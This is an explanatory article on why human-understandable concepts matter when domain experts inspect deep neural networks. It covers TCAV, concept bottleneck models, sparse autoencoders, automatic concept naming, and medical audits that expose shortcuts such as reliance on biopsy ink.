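# Why human-understandable concepts matter when domain experts work with deep neural networks

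## What is a concept in a neural network, and why would an expert want one?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph of the back of an eye, into an output, such as a grade of disease, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the very large number of constants (the weights) used in those steps, adjusting them until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers. Developers have built such networks to read X-rays, grade eye disease and classify tissue samples, often with high accuracy, but it is much harder to explain how any one of them arrives at its answer.

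Explainable AI is the field that works on this difficulty. One branch, concept-based explainable AI, tries to describe what a network does in terms its users already know. Those users are often domain experts, such as dermatologists, biologists or chess masters, who are skilled in the subject of the task but not necessarily in machine learning. Researchers hope that experts who see a network's reasoning in terms like "streaks" or "necrosis", instead of as a table of numbers, will be better able to judge when to rely on the network, find its faults and challenge its conclusions.

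### Activations and concepts

A network consists of layers of small computing units. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The next layer does the same with the activations of the layer before, and the last layer produces one score for each possible answer.

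Anyone with a copy of the model can print every activation for a given photograph. But the list runs to many thousands of numbers, and a dermatologist who reads that unit 1,207 had the value 0.83 learns nothing about the lesion. Nobody assigned the unit a meaning, because training adjusted its weights only to make the final answers come out right. The unit may respond to something dermatology has no word for, or to a mixture of several features that dermatologists name separately.

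*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), an early case for concepts, describes this gap as one between two spaces. The state of the model lies in a space *E*ₘ, whose axes are pixels and activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose axes are concepts, and nobody has a complete list of those concepts. Interpreting a model then means finding a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ. Kim and colleagues allow *g* to fail for some states of the model, and they consider it unavoidable that *g* will miss some human concepts.

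In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as streaks in a photograph of a skin lesion. For pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists necrosis (dead tissue), the tumour border and mitotic figures (dividing cells), among others. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) gives textures, shapes and parts of objects as general examples, and also defines a concept formally. The network turns an input *x* into activations *h*(*x*), and a second function *e*, the extractor, turns the activations into a single number between 0 and 1. The concept is the two steps together, *c*(*x*) = *e*(*h*(*x*)). A useful extractor for "streaks" would give a number near 1 for lesions with streaks and near 0 for lesions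 without, but the formal definition accepts any function with values between 0 and 1, whatever name someone gives it. The word "concept" therefore covers both a property the expert recognises and a number in the model that is supposed to track it, and much of the dispute about the method is over how well the number does so.

Papers often call concepts "abstract", meaning that a concept such as "streaks" fits many different arrangements of pixels and leaves out what distinguishes them. Streaks are still as visible and material as pixels. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the word in this sense when they ask for explanations "at the right level of abstraction", since people tend to think by grouping similar cases together. Some concepts are more abstract than others, and to some extent this difference can be seen inside a network.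 Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of one layer at a time. The classifiers recognised colours easily from any layer, while their accuracy for objects rose in the later layers.

The right level depends on who is asking. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, observe that a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation, while the same term would make the explanation useless to the patient. Whether a concept is human-understandable therefore depends on the person, and for a specialised task that person is usually the expert.

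### What saliency maps leave open

Before concept-based explanations, people usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which are still common. A saliency map is a copy of the image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. Many methods use derivatives to compute how fast the score of a class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and they colour the pixel accordingly. The expert sees a highlighted patch over part of the photograph.

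Marconato and colleagues use a small example to show why a highlighted patch may not be enough to explain a prediction. A model labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and the saliency map marks the car's pixels. Those pixels show a car, something red and something sporty, so the map is compatible with any of the three as the reason for the label. Someone who has only the map cannot tell whether the model should also label a tomato "positive" because it is red, or a grey delivery van because it is a car.

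Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar point with a picture of a dog. She shows two saliency maps of the picture, one of the evidence for a Siberian husky and one of the evidence for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. She explains that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place for every class. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers seldom notice the similarity. She grants the maps one use, finding parts of an image that the classifier ignores.

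Kim and colleagues also raise two practical problems with saliency maps. Each map covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for the class "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression. The person also can't choose which concept to test, because the method scores pixels rather than concepts like "ears".

They also tested what people can learn from such maps. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each image, and trained several networks on versions of the set with more or less reliable captions. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested its accuracy on images without captions. They then showed saliency maps, made by two methods, to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker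 rated how important the object and the caption were to the model. Workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is arguably the worse result, since a person who knows that a map is unclear can at least look for other evidence.

The study is limited because the workers had no relevant expertise and the data were artificial. More important for the case for concepts, the workers saw only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues compared their own concept scores directly with the known answer and found a close match, but they did not ask people to read those scores. The experiment is therefore evidence against saliency maps, but it does not show that people do better with concept scores.

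According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people would rather ask a question like "Did the 'human' concept matter?", or ask which of two concepts mattered more. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) still says that explanations by image region are often insufficient for high-stakes decisions, and gives this as a reason for the move to concepts.

### What experts are supposed to gain

Advocates of concepts promise several benefits, which they often group under the word "trust". It helps to distinguish three of them, because an explanation could provide one but not the others.

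Warranted trust means relying on a model where it is right and not where it is wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the classifier is mostly right on one recognisable kind of case and mostly wrong on another, the user knows when to rely on it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

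Their own, stricter definition counts trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that damage to the model would lower the trust. A user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) keeps "warranted" for this causal sense and uses "appropriate" for a broader one, which is closer to the definition in terms of right and wrong answers. Experiments mostly measure something closer to the broader sense, usually called "appropriate reliance". However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main views of how to assess it and little research on whether they remain valid across domains.

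On any of these definitions, a person who merely follows a model's advice more often has not gained warranted trust. If the model is right most of the time, though, anything that makes people more compliant will raise their average rate of appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

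Jacovi and colleagues also explain why domain experts in particular might profit from seeing a model's reasoning. Trust based on reasoning, which they call intrinsic, has two conditions. The user must grasp the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match what the user already believes good reasoning on the task to be. A layperson has no such beliefs about, say, the grading of tumours, and so cannot gain this kind of trust however simple the model is. A pathologist has plenty of them, and holds them in the form of concepts. (Laypeople can still trust a model for its track record, as they trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.)

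The second benefit is that an expert can check whether the model relies on the properties it should. The expert can do this without using the model's advice or running any risk from it, a position that Jacovi and colleagues compare to that of a teacher assessing pupils. Rudin cites a case from radiology in which researchers found that their network was picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's anatomy. A model with this fault can do well on test images from the same hospitals and then lose accuracy where the equipment differs. Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even an explanation added afterwards, would have revealed the fault. She may be too hopeful about added explanations, because the workers in the caption experiment faced nearly the same question, whether a network was using the writing in a picture, and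 could not tell from saliency maps. A direct answer about the concept "written label" would at least address the radiologist's question.

Discussion goes further than checking. The system gives reasons in the expert's vocabulary, and the expert can reply in the same vocabulary with an objection or advice that changes what the system does. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make the fullest early argument for this in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. People and machines could in principle communicate through raw material alone, such as marked regions of images or recordings of movements. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that for complicated tasks this would put an intolerable mental load on people, though they report no measurement of it. They suggest that the same load may be why humans evolved symbolic language. They therefore want AI systems to have an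 interface made of symbols that already mean something to the user. Abstractions that a system has formed for its own efficiency would not be suitable, since there is little reason to expect them to match human ones.

Kim and colleagues' paper gives an example of what an expert might want to tell a model. The model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4, and it often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). The concept scores indicated that a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 was influencing its level 1 predictions. On seeing this, an eye doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. She could state the correction precisely in her own professional terms, but the method gave her no way to pass it on to the model.

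### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for giving experts concepts runs as follows.

1. Experts reason in concepts.
2. It is possible to express a network's reasoning in those concepts.
3. The concepts named in an explanation really drive the network's output.
4. Each name stands for the same thing in the model as it does for the expert.
5. Experts who see the concepts act better than experts who do not.

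Some of these claims call for experiments, and others need a definition before an experiment would mean anything.

Premise 1, that experts reason in concepts, is a claim about human psychology that its advocates support mostly with observations. Rudin notes that experts explaining how they classified an image point to parts of it and say why each part mattered. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that even basketball players, whose skill is largely tacit, have names for their moves. Both observations concern how people explain themselves. Whether experts also use these concepts to make decisions is a separate empirical question.

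Premise 2 depends largely on what "express" means. Kim and colleagues never promised a complete translation. If an approximation is enough, someone must specify how close it has to be before researchers can measure whether a given network allows it. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately leave open whether AI systems need symbols for their internal reasoning. They propose an interface that would exist alongside the network's own representations and approximate them.

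Premise 3 concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Experiments on the model can test this without human participants. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations, those derived from a finished model that was not built to give them, cannot be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model and could replace it. An explanation can also match many of the model's answers while misdescribing how it reached them. She describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions and "explain" them by a factor that the first model never used. She concludes that for high-stakes decisions developers should build networks whose reasoning is interpretable from the start. The concept bottleneck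 model, a later design in that spirit, first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen post-hoc explanation, arguing that rebuilding a model that already performs well takes substantial resources.

Marconato and colleagues warn that a concept learned from an existing labelled dataset can have a familiar name but a meaning incompatible with the user's. Testing for sameness of meaning (premise 4) first requires defining what it is for a number in a model and a word in a dermatologist's vocabulary to mean the same thing. One answer is concept alignment, which requires the model's concept to respond to changes in the world as the person's concept of the same name does. An explanation can be faithful to the model even when its concepts are not aligned with the user's. For example, a number labelled "streaks" might drive a melanoma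 diagnosis but rise whenever a ruler lies next to the lesion. An explanation that cites "streaks" would then name the actual cause of the output but still mislead the dermatologist.

Only experiments with people can settle whether experts act better when they see concepts (premise 5). Even if the other four premises hold, an expert may ignore a correct explanation or take its mere presence as a sign of quality. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) notes that existing studies of how people interpret concepts have only tested whether concepts help them identify the features a model uses or detect its biases. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown how people would interpret more complex concepts and how that would affect their opinion of a model.

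## How are concepts found in a network or built into it?

To express a network's reasoning in an expert's terms, someone has to tie a word like "streaks" to particular numbers inside the network. There are three ways to do this. An expert can choose a concept and test whether a trained network responds to it. Developers can build a network that has to compute its answer from named concepts. Or an algorithm can search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which a person or another model then names.

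### Testing a finished network for a concept

The best-known test of a trained network is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Kim and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as their experiment with captions and saliency maps. To find out whether a melanoma classifier responds to streaks, a dermatologist would first collect photographs that show streaks and a set of random ones for comparison. For some of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of a concept, which they found with an image search engine. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept can be one that its developers never considered.

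An analyst then feeds both sets to the network and records the activations of one layer. If the layer has 500 units, each photograph becomes a point in a space of 500 dimensions. The analyst fits a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the points for photographs with streaks from those for the random photographs. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the side for photographs with streaks.

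The next step is to work out what a small move in that direction would do to the answer. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations for photograph *x*, and *s* the function by which the later layers turn activations into a melanoma score. The sensitivity of the score to streaks is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*s*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*s* lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and the dot product combines these rates in the proportions that *v* specifies. Saliency maps often use the same kind of derivative, but for one pixel at a time. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step towards "streaks" raises the melanoma score of that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which this happens:

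TCAV score = (number of melanoma photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (number of melanoma photographs)

If the sensitivity is positive for 80 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that raises every photograph's melanoma score very slightly gets 1.0, while one that raises half of them greatly and lowers the rest gets 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use a measure that accounts for the size of each sensitivity.

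A randomly chosen batch of pictures also yields a vector, but that vector's score is meaningless. The analyst therefore repeats the fitting, typically 500 times, with a new set of random comparison pictures each time, and discards the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. For similar concepts, such as dots, stripes and mesh, Kim and colleagues recommend using pictures of the other concepts as the comparison set. The vector for stripes then captures what distinguishes them from dots and mesh.

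A vector that passes the test may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. To check, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example pictures. The vector represents whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the comparison pictures. If all of the dermatologist's pictures of streaks come from one clinic's camera, the vector for streaks may partly represent the camera.

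TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, concept activation regions, that drops this assumption. It requires only that the examples of a concept lie in clusters, which it finds using a classifier with a curved boundary. In some settings it reports a strong link between a concept and a class where TCAV reports a weak one, and its developers attribute this to their more powerful classifier. They may be right, but a more powerful classifier can also pick out a pattern that the network hardly uses.

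Poeta and colleagues consider the main drawback of all post-hoc concept methods to be that the network was not exposed to the concepts during training, so there is no guarantee that it uses them. One response, a method called causal concept effect, changes the image instead of the activations. It uses a generative model to produce versions of an image with and without the concept, then compares the network's outputs. This comes closer to answering the question a dermatologist would ask, but it needs a generator that can add streaks to a lesion without changing anything else.

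### Building the concepts in

Developers who can train a new model can build the concepts in by using a concept bottleneck model, rather than hoping a network has learned them. By 2009, before the approach had this name, researchers had tried it for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary deep networks soon overtook these early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it with deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and compared several ways of training such models.

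The model has two parts. An encoder *g* turns the input *x* into one value for each concept, and a predictor *f* computes the answer from these values alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have exactly one unit per concept. During training, they add a penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the annotation for its concept. Each training example must therefore include the input, the correct answer and the correct value of every concept, but the trained model needs only the input.

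There are three usual ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts from the inputs, and the predictor learns to derive the answer from the annotations themselves.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches an ordinary network with no concepts in it, and a very large λ amounts to sequential training.

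According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning. It also tends to give less accurate answers, because the predictor is trained on true concept values but receives predicted ones when it is used, and these may be wrong.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use for the grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to recognise 200 species of birds from photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the errors. For X-rays, these are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the right value.

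| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the models needed far fewer training examples than the ordinary network to reach a given accuracy. On the birds, independent and sequential training made the model clearly worse at naming the species. Joint training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, with λ set to only 0.01. Its concept values may be useful partly because of leakage, information that does not belong to the concept but helps predict the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a sign of leakage in a jointly trained model, which made much smaller errors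 than a predictor given the true concept values.

The last row also bears on TCAV. An ordinary network has no concept units, so the researchers fitted linear classifiers to its activations, much as TCAV does. These classifiers got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, or about ten of the 112 for an average photograph, while the bottleneck models got about four wrong. Evidently, some of what birders and radiologists look for did not lie along straight directions in the ordinary network's activations, so a post-hoc explanation in those terms would have been imprecise.

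The low error for birds should be interpreted with some caution, though. The attribute annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. A network can therefore do well by recognising the species and assigning its usual attributes, without detecting wing colour in the image. The X-ray annotations avoid this problem because they describe each image separately.

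### An explanation as a short sum

If the predictor is linear, the model's explanation is a list of concept values with a fixed weight for each. The following example is invented. A concept bottleneck model for skin lesions uses two concepts, streaks and irregular network (in dermatology, a "network" is a mesh of brown lines in the skin). Its predictor computes

melanoma score = −1.9 + 3 × streaks + 2 × irregular network

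For one photograph, the encoder predicts 0.1 for streaks and 0.6 for irregular network.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting value) | | | −1.9 |
| Streaks | 3 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Irregular network | 2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.4** |

A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, which here is 0.40. If both values were zero, the score would be −1.9 and the probability 0.13.

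A dermatologist can see from the table that irregular network raised the probability most for this patient, although streaks has the larger weight. But she also needs to know what the values mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) treats a concept value as the probability that the input belongs to the concept. Under this definition, 0.6 means a 60% predicted probability that an irregular network is present. A clinician might well misread it as meaning that the network is moderately irregular.

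The sum is also a faithful explanation of the score, because the model computes the score in exactly this way. It doesn't explain how the encoder computed 0.1 and 0.6, because the encoder is still a deep network with thousands of unlabelled activations.

Not every concept bottleneck model computes its answer as a weighted sum of concepts. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor for birds, but for knees they used a small three-layer network, in which the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Even with a linear predictor, a sum of 112 terms would be hard to use. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used only six concepts and a linear predictor to spare their participants effort. They built their encoder by fitting one classifier per concept to the activations of an already trained network, which they left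 unchanged. This is close to the first steps of TCAV, except that here the answer depends on the classifiers' output.

### Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV and the bottleneck both start from a list of concepts. If no such list exists, or if the aim is to find out what a network has learned on its own, an algorithm can search the activations for patterns.

The simplest algorithms cut the training images into patches, run each patch through the network and write its activations as one row of a large table *A*. They then try to rebuild the table from a small number of directions:

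*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

The matrix *V* contains the directions, and each row of *U* records how much of each direction a patch contains. Different algorithms constrain *U* and *V* differently. K-means clustering assigns each patch to exactly one direction, so each direction represents a group of similar patches. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles to each other that account for as much of the variation as possible, and it allows negative amounts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so it can represent a patch only by adding parts together.

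*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) compares the three methods in three networks, using everyday photographs and a set of skin lesion images, and finds that NMF offers the best compromise. It compares how accurately each method rebuilds the activations, how few directions it needs per patch, how stable the directions are and how well they hold up on unfamiliar images. A direction could meet all of these criteria without resembling anything a dermatologist recognises.

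Since about 2023, much of the work on discovering concepts has moved to sparse autoencoders. These are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. This would explain why single units are so hard to interpret. Unit 1,207, for example, would respond to a mixture because it takes part in many features at once.

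An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. As *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains for medical readers, the usual purpose is compression, so the middle layer is narrower than the input. A sparse autoencoder has a middle layer that is wider than the input, but it may use only a few of the units there at a time. In one common version, the computation for an activation vector *x* is

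*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *b*′)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *b*′ to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Because only *k* features can be active for any input, each feature has to be useful by itself, and the hope is that useful features will also be recognisable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that this is the same kind of factorisation as before, except that a neural network computes the values in *z*, which are a row of *U*.

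In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) applied the method to a system that searches medical literature. The system represents each question and each passage as a vector of 1,024 or 3,072 numbers, depending on the version, and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns need while they take retinoids, a group of drugs, the search ranked the right passage only 23rd. The features suggest why. Those named "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured a wrong passage that mentions these things outright, and only "infant health" favoured the passage with the answer.

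### Where the names come from

A discovered feature is identified only by a number until someone names it. Network Dissection, an early naming method, used a collection of pictures in which people had marked and labelled many objects, parts and textures. It gave each unit the label whose marked regions overlapped most with the regions where the unit was active. Poeta and colleagues note that the method can't detect a concept missing from the collection, even one that people would recognise at once.

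Language models removed the need for a fixed collection. Researchers usually gather texts that activate a feature strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They test the answer by giving a model only the description and asking it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure. The language model is given ten texts, ranging from those that activate the feature strongly to those that don't activate it, and is asked for a description of at most 20 words. The description is then tested on 50 texts by comparing the predicted level of activation with the real one.

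For images, a vision-language model can write the descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a medical model, MedGemma, to describe what five scans that strongly activate a feature have in common. A separate copy of MedGemma is then given the same scans and has to pick the right description out of five. A correct choice shows that the description fits those scans better than the other four do, but does not show whether it fits new scans.

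Several recent studies have examined how well such names fit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for features that fail to activate when they should. They used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, built for a small language model. Another language model wrote new texts similar to those that activate each feature, and they counted how often the feature activated on them. Among 1,347 features with excellent scores on the usual test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human raters then compared the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with real texts that did activate it, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

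About 6% of these well-named features had a serious gap. The share across the whole autoencoder is probably higher, because the method first had to discard features that were very rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got wider.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, started from human labels instead and checked whether the autoencoder had matching features. They used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. Every type of autoencoder they tried did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the labels, so the information was in the network, but the autoencoder had not isolated it as single features. One reason is that an autoencoder may split a concept such as "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another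 for bellies. The match improved when the researchers allowed up to three features per attribute.

They then used a generative model to change one attribute of the bird in each photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and left the rest of the picture the same. A feature that stands for spotted breasts should switch on when the spots are added. With one common type of autoencoder, features matched the labels better as size increased, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches must have come from features that tend to occur together with an attribute but don't depend on it. A test that only compared features with labels would have missed this failure of concept alignment.

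A feature's label can be accurate for some genomes and not others. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers reported a feature for prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some it marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it gave a noisy signal or responded to unrelated sequences. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier trained to find prophages. That is impressive for a feature that nobody trained for this task, but a biologist annotating a single genome can't tell from the average whether the label will be accurate there.

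Smaller mismatches are also easy to find. In another of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, someone asks how kidney stones affect quality of life, and one of the active features is named "pandemic impact". The feature may well respond to the effects of any illness on people's lives, and its name may reflect only the examples that activate it most strongly.

### Concept lists and labels from language models

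Language models can also do part of the preparation for bottleneck models. A developer asks one to describe melanoma, or a parrot, and splits the description into distinctive phrases, such as "a bird with bright feathers". Poeta and colleagues call these textual concepts. To label the images, the developer can use a vision-language model, which turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space. The closer an image's vector is to the vector for "streaks", the higher the image's value for that concept.

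Automatic labeling mainly saves annotation work. The knee data contain 36,369 data points with ten concepts each, or about 364,000 values, and labeling them requires people who can read an X-ray. Even Bogani and colleagues' small model for two species of sparrow used 28,470 concept values to train its encoder, while 51 birds were enough for its predictor. With automatic labels, a developer can add another concept by typing another phrase.

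The same technique can search a trained network for a long list of concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matches the inner components of a skin-lesion model against phrases that dermatologists would expect, such as "regular border" or "smooth border", and phrases that should play no part in a diagnosis, such as "ruler visible", "band-aid" and "purple skin marker". Someone using TCAV would have to collect a set of pictures for each concept.

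Automatic labels can be wrong, and how often depends on how well the labelling model covers the field. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that the vision-language models it had used for everyday photographs tended to give generic, non-medical labels for features of a melanoma model, so the researchers switched to a stronger one. *DDxBasis* (2026) uses MONET, a vision-language model for dermatology, to name directions in a skin-lesion model, then checks the names against regions that dermatologists had marked on 2,590 lesions. This check still requires expert annotation, but only once and for a sample.

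### What each route asks of the expert

Poeta and colleagues suggest that people choosing a method first ask whether they can modify the model and whether they have annotated concepts. These questions concern the developer's resources, but the choice also determines when domain experts do their work and what kind of judgement they have to make.

TCAV requires the least input, only a guess about which concept matters and a few dozen example pictures, but it tests only the concepts that someone thinks to try. A dermatologist who tests for streaks and irregular pigment network won't learn whether the model relies on rulers in the images unless she also collects pictures of rulers.

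For a bottleneck model, experts must choose all the concepts before training, because the model is not meant to use any concept missing from the list when it produces an answer. They must also agree often enough on when each concept is present to annotate thousands of cases. If a language model drafts the list and a vision-language model labels the images, experts only need to remove bad concepts, add missing ones and check a sample of the labels.

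Discovery doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, so it can find concepts that no expert would have listed. Of the six directions in *DDxBasis*, five followed the steps of a dermatologist's examination, and the sixth separated lesions that had been cut out from lesions under follow-up. An expert then has to look at examples of each feature, decide whether its name fits, and look for cases where the feature should be active but isn't. Nobody will do this for all 4,096 features of even a medium-sized autoencoder, so in practice an automatic score determines which ones the expert sees.

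## Can experts use concepts to check what a model relies on?

A dermatologist who consults a model about a patient wants to know whether its answer for that patient is right, while an auditor wants to know which properties the model relies on across many images and whether it should. In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor measures how strongly each concept on a list influences the model's output, then compares the results with what experts in the field look for.

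### An eye-disease model and a skin-lesion model

Kim and colleagues' audit of the diabetic retinopathy model is still the clearest example. Doctors grade this eye disease by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment, and different signs are typical of different levels. The researchers computed TCAV scores for these signs at particular levels and discussed the results with a medical expert. At level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level scored high and an irrelevant concept scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did the aneurysms more typical of level 2. This was consistent with the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate.

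The audit therefore suggested a cause for a known error, in terms an eye doctor could assess. But nobody removed the aneurysms from the pictures, or weakened their influence in the network, to see whether the errors stopped. Also, most of the signs on the list were ones doctors already use.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent audit with a much longer list of concepts and tested their findings on altered pictures. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, they asked OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that take pictures and text and answer in text, whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. When they added a few solved examples to the question, one of the models got better at classifying lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. To find out why, they tested 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatological terms.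 They used a vision-language model to score how well each word fitted each photograph. The rest of the procedure resembles TCAV, with one direction in the activations for each word.

Two of the terms that raised the score were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The photographs that best matched these directions mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding. A model that relies on the ink is using a sign of a doctor's suspicion instead of the lesion's appearance. The scores also suggested that ink mattered on dark skin with or without the solved examples, but on light skin only without them. Janizek and colleagues then drew ink marks on generated pictures of bare skin. As they had predicted, the model's answers changed in these three conditions but not in the fourth, light skin with solved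 examples.

In a second model, words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the malignancy score. The model also gave lower scores to generated pictures of faces and scalps than to pictures of plain skin. The researchers warn that this could lead to missed cancers.

The audit needed expert knowledge, first to see that "purpura" was really ink and then to know why ink appears next to suspicious lesions. The experts were the researchers themselves, who work in radiology and dermatology at Stanford and had designed the method, so it is unclear whether a practising dermatologist could have done the same. The models were small research models, not medical products. Earlier work had already found that skin-lesion classifiers rely on ink, but the audit found that this reliance depended on the wording of the question and on the patient's skin tone.

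### Concepts that are present but unused

Researchers test whether a network contains a concept by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but later layers may not use it.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a layer has only two units. The first, *h*₁, responds to streaks and the second, *h*₂, to rulers, and the later layers compute

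melanoma score = 2 × *h*₁

A probe can detect rulers from *h*₂ even though rulers don't affect the score. A causal test changes the activations and recomputes the output. Adding 1 to *h*₁ raises the score by 2, while adding 1 to *h*₂ leaves it unchanged, so the model uses streaks but not rulers.

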